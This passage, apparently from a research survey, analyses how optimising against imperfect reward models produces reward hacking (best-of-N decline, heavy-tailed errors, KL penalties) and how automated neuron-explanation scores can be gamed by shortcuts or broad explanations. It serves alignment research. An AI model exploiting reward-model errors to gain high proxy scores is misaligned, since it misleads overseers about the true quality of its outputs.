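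These limits are not the result of a loose inequality. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over every true reward with a given correlation. If G is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst-case true gain is

r·G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

This reaches zero at the same point as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. So with a correlation of 0.9 and more than 29 draws, best-of-N does worse than a random pick for at least one true reward. Correlation alone can't rule out that reward, however unlikely it may be in practice.

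Both results assume that the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes does. The correlation provides no information about any other behaviour, and Liu and colleagues point out that the true reward for such behaviour could be arbitrarily bad.

A negative bound does not prove that optimisation will do harm. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy can raise the bound above zero. Despite its factor of 1/r, the bound does not favour weak correlations, because it can never exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which shrinks as r does.

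In five test environments, including the traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues confirmed that the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. Optimising the proxy without restraint then lowered the true reward below the base policy's level in all five. In the language-model test, where a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy, the true reward fell from the base policy's 16.4 to 9.2. Optimising with a χ² penalty instead raised it slightly, to 16.9.

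### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers who train language models on a reward usually penalise a different distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages the logarithm of the frequency ratio:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) · log[π(x) / π₀(x)]

Large ratios affect KL far less than χ² because KL takes their logarithm. For best-of-N sampling, KL equals log N − (N − 1)/N. It rises only from 1.8 to 5.9 as N increases from 16 to 1,000, while χ² rises nearly seventyfold.

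*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty protects against errors in the reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. Whether the penalty protects against the error depends on whether X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of X exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

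If the proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the base model. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ (for x above 1). Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises the average score by about 15, or 17 standard deviations. Its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.02. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, producing scores above 10,000 at the same rate would require a KL divergence of about 50,000.

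Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value V is light-tailed, its average must return to the base model's level as KL divergence approaches zero. If the error gives the proxy a heavy tail, the proxy can then go to infinity with no gain in true value, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that policies with this property exist, but they don't show that training will find them. They think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence.

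When the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, the best policy's true value instead grows without limit as the developer relaxes the KL penalty, provided that V itself has no upper limit. Under slightly stronger conditions, the same difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed error appears when the developer keeps only responses above a score threshold and raises the threshold.

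It matters a great deal whether the error is independent of the true value, V. Kwa and colleagues describe an error that is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V, but is not independent of it. V follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy equals V except when V is between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go almost entirely to responses in that middle range with large positive noise, and their average true value tends to zero, the same as for a random response.

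Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the independence assumption. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when true value and error are both light-tailed. Dependence can still do harm, because in the counterexample both are light-tailed and selection gains nothing.

No rank statistic can show whether a KL penalty will work. An order-preserving transformation can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by compressing a heavy-tailed reward into a bounded range, but it leaves Spearman's ρ and pairwise accuracy unchanged. The transformation may also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system whose clipped rewards would leave it with no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

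Pearson's correlation is not much more helpful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calculates the correlation among the top-scoring share of cases, again with independent errors. With normal errors, the correlation falls very slowly as that share shrinks. With power-law errors, whose tails shrink like a power of 1/x, it can turn negative, so that a higher score among the top cases tends to go with a lower true value.

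As a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors, they suggest selecting a share of cases no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. A correlation of 0.99 then supports selecting the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. With normal errors, by their rough formula, a correlation of 0.99 would support selecting a share as small as about one in 50 billion. The same correlation can therefore justify very different amounts of selection, depending on how thick the errors' tails are, which the correlation doesn't measure.

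They illustrate this with a simulated recommender system, tested with a measure that underestimates how much users' tastes shift towards what they are shown. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure had a 0.8 correlation with true performance. The algorithm that scored best on the measure had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm available.

### The tails of real reward models

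The reward models measured so far seem to have light-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were also close to normal, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

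Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token strings that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama but gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so it would exploit the reward model poorly. A stronger search might find a better string.

Later work is consistent with this. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments had to add heavy tails artificially. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) fitted a normal curve to the top 20% of scores that a Skywork reward model gave to attempts at competition maths problems. The curve fit well in all nine of the paper's additional examples,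 even though the rest of each distribution was skewed and had several peaks.

All of this concerns the tails of the scores, but the theorems are about the tails of the errors. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but don't show that the errors are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect the errors are not independent, because earlier experiments found that optimising small reward models for long enough lowers true quality, which would not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent.

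### Best-of-N as an average over score quantiles

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study best-of-N directly, without a KL penalty and for true rewards that have a maximum. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at score quantile u, so that Q(0.99) is the average for responses that outscore 99% of the others. The expected true reward of the best of N is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

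In this standard formula, the factor N·u^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's quantile. The density is flat for one draw, but with 64 draws, 47% of its weight lies above the 99th percentile, where a defect would hardly affect a benchmark average. The formula uses only the order of the scores, not their values.

The gain from one more draw has a similar form:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

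Here u^N is the chance that the first N responses all fall below quantile u, and 1 − u is the chance that the next one lands above it. When the new response replaces the old winner, the value changes by the difference in Q between their quantiles. If Q rises throughout, more draws never lower V(N). If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) also has a single peak, so it is safe to stop at the first draw that doesn't raise V(N). The opening example is of this kind, with Q rising up to the 99.9th percentile and then collapsing.

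Gui and colleagues also calculate how long a bad tail can go unnoticed. Suppose two reward models have the same Q curve except in the top share δ of scores. Then their best-of-N values differ by at most

(r_max − r_min) · [1 − (1 − δ)^N] ≤ (r_max − r_min) · N·δ

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible true rewards. For δ = 0.001 the square bracket is 1.6% at N = 16 and 63% at N = 1,000, the same percentages as in the opening example. A defect in the top δ of scores therefore has little effect until N is about 1/δ. It follows that no test with a limited number of draws can guarantee that more draws would be safe. For any such test, Gui and colleagues construct a second curve that gives nearly the same results up to that number and later falls back to the value of a random pick.

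### Four kinds of error

Whether Q turns down depends on the errors. Suppose that each response is either right (true reward 1) or wrong (0), and that its score is the true reward plus an independent error with density p. A right response needs an error of s − 1 to reach a score of s, and a wrong one needs an error of s. Bayes' rule then gives

log-odds of being right at score s = overall log-odds + log[p(s − 1) / p(s)]

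For normal errors, the ratio p(s − 1)/p(s) grows without limit as s rises, because each extra unit of error is less likely relative to the one before. A very high score is therefore strong evidence that a response is right. Laplace errors have exponential tails, so their density falls by the same factor with each extra unit, and the ratio levels off at a constant. If half the responses are right and the Laplace scale is 1, the top scorers are right 73% of the time, and drawing more responses doesn't raise that figure. For heavy-tailed errors, the ratio returns to 1 as s rises, so an extreme score carries no information about which responses are right.

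Gui and colleagues prove the same results for graded rewards. They add a fourth case, in which the size of the error depends on the true reward.

| Error | Average true reward at the very top scores | Effect of more draws |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The highest possible | Never hurt |
| Laplace | Between the overall average and the highest possible | Never hurt, but stop helping |
| Heavy-tailed (Student-t, Pareto, log-normal) | The overall average | Eventually lose all the gain |
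| Normal, with a spread that depends on true reward | The level at which errors spread most | Can end below a random pick |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone reassured by light tails. If a reward model is least consistent on bad responses, the highest scores eventually go to bad responses, even though every error is normally distributed, because a wider spread matters more than a higher average at extreme scores.

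Simulations by Gui and colleagues matched the theory. Their main test covered 54 combinations of error type and correlation, with up to 512 draws. The four heaviest-tailed error types produced a decline in true reward at every correlation tested from 0.5 to 0.95, although a higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller. For the heaviest-tailed type, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 draws to 32 and reduced the fall from the peak from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true reward.

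When errors were most spread out on bad responses, four of six simulated conditions declined, including one with a rank accuracy of 0.83, and the worst ended below random selection.

### A statistic for the top scores and tests on real responses

To detect such failures, Gui and colleagues propose a statistic they call tail excess. It is the average true reward among responses above score quantile τ, minus the average among all responses:

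T(τ) = [1 / (1 − τ)] · ∫_τ¹ [Q(u) − E(R)] du

A negative value means that the top-scoring responses are worse than average.

Their first test on real responses used 256 answers from a Qwen model to each of 500 problems in MATH-500 and 1,319 in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Four reward models scored the answers, either with the question or without it. With the question, none of the declines in accuracy was statistically clear. Without it, one reward model, Tulu-3 8B, failed on MATH-500, where accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by N = 256. The missing question was probably not the only cause, because the failure disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question and the usual chat format stayed intact.

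The second test covered 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt from four language models released in 2024. Gui and colleagues measured tail excess in the top four of each set of 32 responses. It was negative in 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
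|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

Rank accuracy alone is enough to make all of these look suspect. The highest value in the table is 0.537, barely better than guessing. The reward models ranked these programs poorly in general, not just at the top.

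Rank accuracy predicted when limiting N would help about as well as tail excess did. Gui and colleagues used half the data to choose a limit and the other half to check whether it helped. It clearly helped in 9 of 130 cases, eight of them on MBPP+. Tail excess predicted these cases with an AUC (the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.983, and rank accuracy with 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. On the six combinations in the table, the limits raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 draws. A softer selection rule, which favours high scores without always taking the highest, gave almost the same gain.

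This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it covers only tasks with checkable answers and at most 32 draws. The opening example would also have passed this test, since its decline from the peak is negligible at N = 32. Best-of-N also doesn't change the model that writes the responses. Finding out what happens when that model does change requires experiments that train policies on reward models of known accuracy.

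A reward model's result also depended on which model wrote the responses it scored. Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. Across the six failing reward models, the wrong programs with top scores tended to look more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to include documentation, though Gui and colleagues do not claim that this caused the high scores.

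Tail excess, like Spearman's ρ, is invariant to any order-preserving change in the scores. It can detect faults that ρ misses because it measures only the top of the ranking. However, the cutoff τ has to suit the number of draws. In the opening example, the top 1% of scores has a tail excess of about +40 percentile points because nine in ten of those responses are excellent. Only a cutoff near the top 0.1% reveals the ten bad ones, and that requires true labels for responses so rare that a small validation set would probably contain none.

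In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the shape of the tail from the scores alone, without labels. Their method selects more cautiously when the tail is heavy, which they define as many scores crowding near the maximum. They report better results than fixed selection rules on maths, multiple-choice and preference tests. Gui and colleagues lacked the data to run this method on their responses, but a simpler score-only measure of tail spread had an AUC of 0.355, worse than guessing. In general, scores alone can't show whether the top-scoring responses are good, because two reward models can produce identical score distributions even if one ranks the best responses highest and the other ranks the worst highest.

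## Controlled tests of scores for neuron and feature explanations

Explanation scores are easier to test than reward models. Researchers can make a correct description of a neuron worse in a known way and see whether the score falls. They can also test scores on neurons whose function they already know. In such tests, Pearson's correlation does well when the sample reflects ordinary inputs, but badly when half the sample consists of the neuron's strongest activations, as it does in the samples researchers usually use.

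### How simulation scoring works

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method now known as simulation scoring. GPT-4 first writes an explanation of a neuron from excerpts of text where the neuron is active. Then, using only the explanation, it predicts the neuron's activations in a set of scoring excerpts. The score is Pearson's r between the predicted and real activations, calculated over the tokens of all the scoring excerpts together.

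Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 2, 4 and 10, and GPT-4 predicts 5, 6, 7 and 10. The correlation is 1, even though GPT-4 predicts moderate activity on the first token, where the neuron is silent. Other errors in magnitude lower the correlation. If GPT-4 predicts 0 for the first token and 10 for the other three, the correlation is 0.62.

OpenAI also raised scores by having GPT-4 think up possible counterexamples to an explanation, then revise the explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

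The choice of scoring excerpts mattered more than the missing scale. A typical neuron is inactive on most text, so a small random sample may contain no activity to predict. OpenAI therefore used top-and-random sampling, which mixes excerpts where the neuron is most active with random ones. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe this as standard practice. It biases the score but makes it less noisy without having to simulate hundreds of excerpts.

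One check on the bias is to score the same explanations on random excerpts alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) did this and got significantly lower scores, although the features still beat the baselines.

Top-and-random sampling also gives credit for recognising which excerpts are the active ones, even if the simulator can't tell which tokens in them matter. Chen separates the two kinds of credit with an exact formula:

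r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpt averages. η² is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A simulator that predicted each excerpt's true average activation for every token in that excerpt would score η.

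For 400 of OpenAI's neurons, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. OpenAI's files list the five most active excerpts first. Predicting activity throughout those five scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 can't have used this shortcut because it did not see the order, but a score of 0.2 on such a sample is no evidence that a simulator can pick out the right tokens.

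### An audit of 300 high-scoring explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the explanations that OpenAI's method rated best, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 with a score of at least 0.8. They checked whether each neuron activates on everything its explanation covers by having GPT-3.5 list 20 matching words or phrases and put each in a sentence. They also checked whether the neuron activates on anything else by searching a large corpus for text that activated it and having GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered that text.

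Average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the phrases that should have activated a neuron failed to do so. Average recall, another name for sensitivity, was 0.50, so the explanations covered half of the text that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not to "Thursday". The F1 score averaged 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons.

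The audit was strict in that it counted any activation above zero, whereas simulation scores depend mostly on strong activations. An explanation that described only the strong activations could therefore have a high simulation score and low recall. Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the simulation score, but this is weak evidence about the score's value in general, because every explanation in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1.

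Low precision is harder to excuse, but Huang and colleagues show that an imprecise explanation can still get a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's sample had ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. The top excerpts all contain "2000", so the mistake can lower the score only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%. If none does, the explanation can get a perfect score with a precision of 50%.

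Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output in the way the explanations suggest. They replaced a neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another, for example while the model completed "The year after 2023 is". They found little or no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their explanations. Correlation with activations could not have shown this, because it measures when a neuron is active and not how the neuron affects the output.

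### A rare feature and two wrong explanations

The same problem can be worked out exactly for a feature that has an activation of 1 on 0.1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. One explanation is too broad: it covers all the tokens where the feature fires and an equal number where it doesn't. Another is too narrow and covers half of the tokens where it fires. With yes-or-no values, Pearson's r is the phi coefficient. If γ is the share of tokens on which the feature fires, the broad explanation's correlation over all tokens is

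r = √[(1 − 2γ) / 2(1 − γ)]

This is 0.71 for γ = 0.001. The last column below gives the average correlation on a sample of 25 tokens where the feature fires and 25 random tokens.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | r on all tokens | r on top-and-random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Too broad | 50% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Too narrow | 100% | 50% | 0.71 | 0.58 |

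The two wrong explanations are equally bad over all tokens. On the top-and-random sample, the broad one looks perfect and the narrow one looks worse than it is. The broad explanation's mistakes are all on silent tokens, and the 25 random tokens include one of these mistakes only 2.5% of the time. Generating several explanations and keeping the one that scores highest on such samples therefore gives almost no protection against broad ones.

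Oikarinen and colleagues point out that correct weighting can remove the bias from oversampling. But weighting can't reveal a mistake that the sample doesn't contain, and a random sample would need about 3,000 tokens to have a 95% chance of including even one of the extra tokens.

### Eighteen statistics and two kinds of damage

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two mistakes into a general test of 18 statistics from 19 earlier studies and standard practice. They represent an explanation as a list of labels showing which inputs contain the concept. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the positive labels, which makes the explanation too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels at random until their number doubles, which makes it too broad. A useful statistic should fall in both tests. After rescaling all statistics to run from 0 to 1, Oikarinen and colleagues pass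 a statistic if it falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons in each test, both on real neurons and on simulated ones that match a concept exactly.

A separate test uses units of known function, such as the output neuron for one class in an image classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pair of neuron and candidate explanation, then measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones. Their measure, meta-AUPRC, is the area under the precision–recall curve for finding the correct pairs. It is 1 if every correct pair outscores every incorrect one and near 0 for guessing.

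The table shows 12 of the statistics. The two middle columns give the share of real neurons for which the score fell.

| Statistic | Missing labels | Extra labels | Meta-AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
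| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80% | 60% | 0.34 |
| Spearman | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |

Only the metrics in the first four rows passed, along with intersection over union, which always ranks explanations in the same order as F1. Pearson's correlation was the best on ordinary samples, but did slightly worse than recall with top-and-random sampling. This makes sense because a sample full of top activations mainly tests whether the explanation covers them, which is what recall measures. Human evaluations often have the same weakness, since they usually show people only the inputs that activate a neuron most.

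Rare activation explains most of the failures. When a concept is present in half the inputs, doubling its positive labels changes the labels of the other half, and 15 of the 18 statistics reliably detect this on simulated neurons. When it is present in one input in a thousand, the extra labels affect only 0.1% of inputs. Accuracy then falls by 0.001 and balanced accuracy by 0.0005, while F1 still falls by a third because it excludes true negatives.

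Spearman's correlation is affected most because it weights every input's rank equally. If the feature's activation on the other 99.9% of tokens is tiny and varies slightly, rather than being exactly zero, a perfectly correct yes-or-no explanation has a Spearman correlation of only about 0.05. Most of the ranking is then noise that no explanation could predict. Pearson's r stays close to 1 if the real activations are far larger than the noise. Top-and-random sampling removes much of the noise, which helps explain why it raises Spearman's result from 0.09 to 0.34. Two influential studies of sparse autoencoder features, one on Claude 3 Sonnet, used this version.

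Invariance to shifts is an advantage here. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of concept neurons, a change that the next layer of a network could easily cancel. The meta-AUPRC of cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while that of Pearson correlation stayed at 0.89.

Precision failed the missing-labels test but came within 0.01 of F1 on neurons of known function, so passing both tests is a poor guide to small differences between statistics. Most of the known neurons were in final layers, and neurons in hidden layers may behave differently. Random labels also exaggerate the problem somewhat. When Oikarinen and colleagues broadened explanations to a real parent category, top-and-random Pearson detected the change for 70% of neurons in an image model, up from 47% with random labels but still well short of a pass.

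### Errors of magnitude

Oikarinen and colleagues damaged explanations only by making them cover the wrong set of inputs. They did not test explanations that covered the right inputs with the wrong strengths, so Pearson's success in these tests does not show that it can detect errors of level or spread. It cannot detect them, because its formula removes differences in level and spread.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested whether scoring methods detect errors in activation magnitude. For 80 synthetic features, they swapped the high and middle activations without changing which inputs activated the feature. They then checked whether each method scored the correct explanation higher than the reversed one. Their own method did so for all 80 features, and a method that predicts activations in fixed bins, like OpenAI's, did so for 67. Methods that consider only whether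 the feature is active did so for at most 22, because the swap doesn't change when the feature is active.

Zhang and Wang's method gives a language model the explanation and three examples, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's range, and asks it to put the examples in order. The score is the share of questions in which the model orders all three correctly, and random guessing would score one in six. Because the score uses only order, it would not detect an explanation that got the order right but exaggerated the differences between examples.

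Zhang and Wang also object to weighting all features equally when averaging scores. In a typical sparse autoencoder with thousands of features, the ten that fire most often supply 7.8% of the total activation on an input. Across more than 600 autoencoders, they found that the quarter of features contributing most had slightly worse explanations, with 61.8% of orderings correct compared with 64.1% for the rest. An average over all features would hide this gap, which did not appear in two of the seven autoencoder designs.

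### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues popularised two methods that need less compute. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and a passage and decides whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Both methods treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier. Paulo and colleagues argue that this loses little information, because a sparse feature is inactive almost everywhere and most of its variance comes from whether it is active at all.

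Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B would cost about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Detection and fuzzing also matched human ratings about as well as simulation did, with Spearman correlations across 81 explanations of 0.59 for detection, 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.60 for simulation. However, the raters' four options ranged from "not related" to a full description of the activation, and none was for an explanation that was too broad.

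Paulo and colleagues tested each explanation on 100 passages that activated the feature, spread evenly over its activation range, and 100 that did not. Explanations written from only the strongest activations were good at ruling out passages where the feature was inactive, but they often failed to cover weaker activations. Scoring on top examples alone would miss this fault.

Testing on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages still hides that an explanation is too broad, for the same reason that a balanced validation set hides a judge's low precision. Suppose an explanation covers every passage that activates a feature and 10% of those that don't. Its accuracy on an even split is 95%. But if the feature is active in 0.1% of passages, only about 1% of the passages the explanation covers activate it.

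The practice continues, often with smaller samples. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests explanations of 100 neurons, each on ten examples that activate the neuron and ten that don't. The explanations scored 0.866 for its sparse model and 0.667 for a dense model of the same width. This large gap is good evidence that the sparse model's neurons are easier to describe, but the 0.866 doesn't measure precision on ordinary text.

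Fuzzing scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Chen examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their explanations. The site had trimmed most of the active passages so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the explanation, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

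Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. If the marks on the inactive passages were really placed at random, the rule's accuracy would be 0.880. A second rule only counted the marks, so its accuracy of 0.969 did not depend on where they were in the inactive passages. Chen found no sign that the language models used the middle-token shortcut, though only 16 examples per model could have shown it.

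To remove that shortcut from simulation scoring, Chen cut passages from ordinary text at random points. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Its average simulation score for 49 features was 0.331 on these passages, down from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, so the features kept roughly the same order even though 44 of the 49 scores fell. The passages also differed in length and in their share of inactive examples, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop. When the explanations were shuffled among features, Jev scored 0.013, which is strong evidence that it was using them. Chen recommends reporting each score alongside the best result possible without the explanation.

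### Trained and random transformers

Even an accurate explanation may describe something the model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights, which can't produce sensible text. As a further control, they fed trained models fresh random noise in place of each token, so that no token had a consistent meaning.

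For the largest model, fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The trained and random versions differed more for smaller models, and earlier work on one-layer models also found a clear difference. So the scores can sometimes separate trained models from random ones, but not reliably.

The scores may still have been accurate, because features in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, and a feature that fires on one particular word is easy to describe correctly. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A fuzzing score measures how well an explanation fits a feature, not whether the feature is worth explaining. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what a model learned,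 unless the same procedure gives a clearly lower score on a random model.

### Repeating the score on new examples

Researchers who use scores to pick out individual features also need the scores to be repeatable. van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 features in each of two models several times, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation:

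ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time, and an ICC near 0 means differences between features are no larger than the noise. When only the random draw of activating examples changed, the ICC was −0.02 in one model and −0.05 in the other for simulation scores, 0.18 and 0.07 for detection, and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing. The ten features with the best simulation scores on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another.

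Averages over many features mostly hid this. In the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, although the scores of individual features rose and fell. The autoencoder's design accounted for less than 7% of the variance in that model's simulation scores, while the random draw of examples accounted for 59%. A published difference between two designs could therefore easily come from the examples.

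Simulation scores can be more stable than this. Rewording the explanations barely affected them, with an ICC of 0.86 in one model and 0.93 in the other. Chen also found that Jev's scores on 49 features were far more repeatable, with estimates of 0.925 and 0.888 from splitting each set of passages in half. The two studies used different scorers and passages, so it makes sense to measure repeatability for each procedure.

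### Free-text explanations of single activations

A newer kind of explainer describes a model's whole activation at one point in a text, instead of one feature across many texts. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do this with two models. One writes a description of the activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The first model's training reward is higher when the reconstruction is more accurate.

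Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined what this reward leaves out. The method rescales every activation h, and every reconstruction ĥ, to length 1. The squared error is then

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2(h · ĥ)

The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is their cosine similarity, so the reward depends only on direction. A weak activation and a strong one in the same direction get the same score.

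The reward also misses some differences in direction. If an explanation is compatible with several activations, the second model minimizes its expected error by pointing towards their average, μ, which gives an error of 2 − 2‖μ‖. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that narrows this to left or right is informative, but the average of left and right is zero, as is the average of all four directions. The lowest expected error is therefore 2 with or without the explanation, so the information does not increase the writer's reward.

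Lek and colleagues then compared the explanations with the text that had produced the activations. For the four sets of models that Anthropic released, a language model acting as judge rated between 76% and 93% of the explanations' claims as unsupported or contradicted by the text. One explanation they quote, for a sentence about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, gives three different names, all wrong.

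The explanations were still informative. A language model that saw only the explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A claim that the text does not support can also be a correct description of the activation, because a model may represent something the text does not mention, but this argument is less convincing for invented names.

Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and tracked reconstruction accuracy alongside an index of unsupported claims and writing faults. The two rose together, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. A rising reconstruction score is therefore no sign that the claims are becoming more reliable. Because both measures changed as training went on, the correlations don't prove that better reconstruction causes more made-up claims. Training did not reduce made-up claims, although Anthropic's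 researchers had expected it to because deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

In Lek and colleagues' alternative, the second model uses the explanation to recover the activation from a noisy copy, which rewards the left-or-right information in the example above. This alternative kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported claims. The new reward still measures how well an explanation helps predict an activation, so a false claim can increase the reward if it improves the prediction.

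## Experiments on reward-model accuracy and the policies it produces

Developers often compare reward models by pairwise accuracy, but their goal is a good policy at the end of training. Checking whether accuracy predicts policy quality takes a lot of compute, because every data point requires training a language model. The experiments so far suggest that accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N sampling fairly well and the results of reinforcement learning less well. This seems to be partly because reinforcement learning uses the size of reward differences, which accuracy doesn't measure.

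### What training uses and accuracy discards

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Let the margin m be r(chosen) − r(rejected). The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), and training minimises the average of

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

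| Margin | Probability given to the chosen response | Loss | Counts towards accuracy as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | right |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.644 | right |
| −0.1 | 47.5% | 0.744 | wrong |
| −5 | 0.7% | 5.007 | wrong |

The loss depends on the size and sign of each margin, but accuracy depends only on the sign. If one reward model has margins of 5, 5, 5 and −0.1 on four pairs, and another has 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −5, both have an accuracy of 75%, but their average losses are 0.19 and 1.73. The second model's loss is higher because its correct margins are close to zero and its one wrong margin is large.

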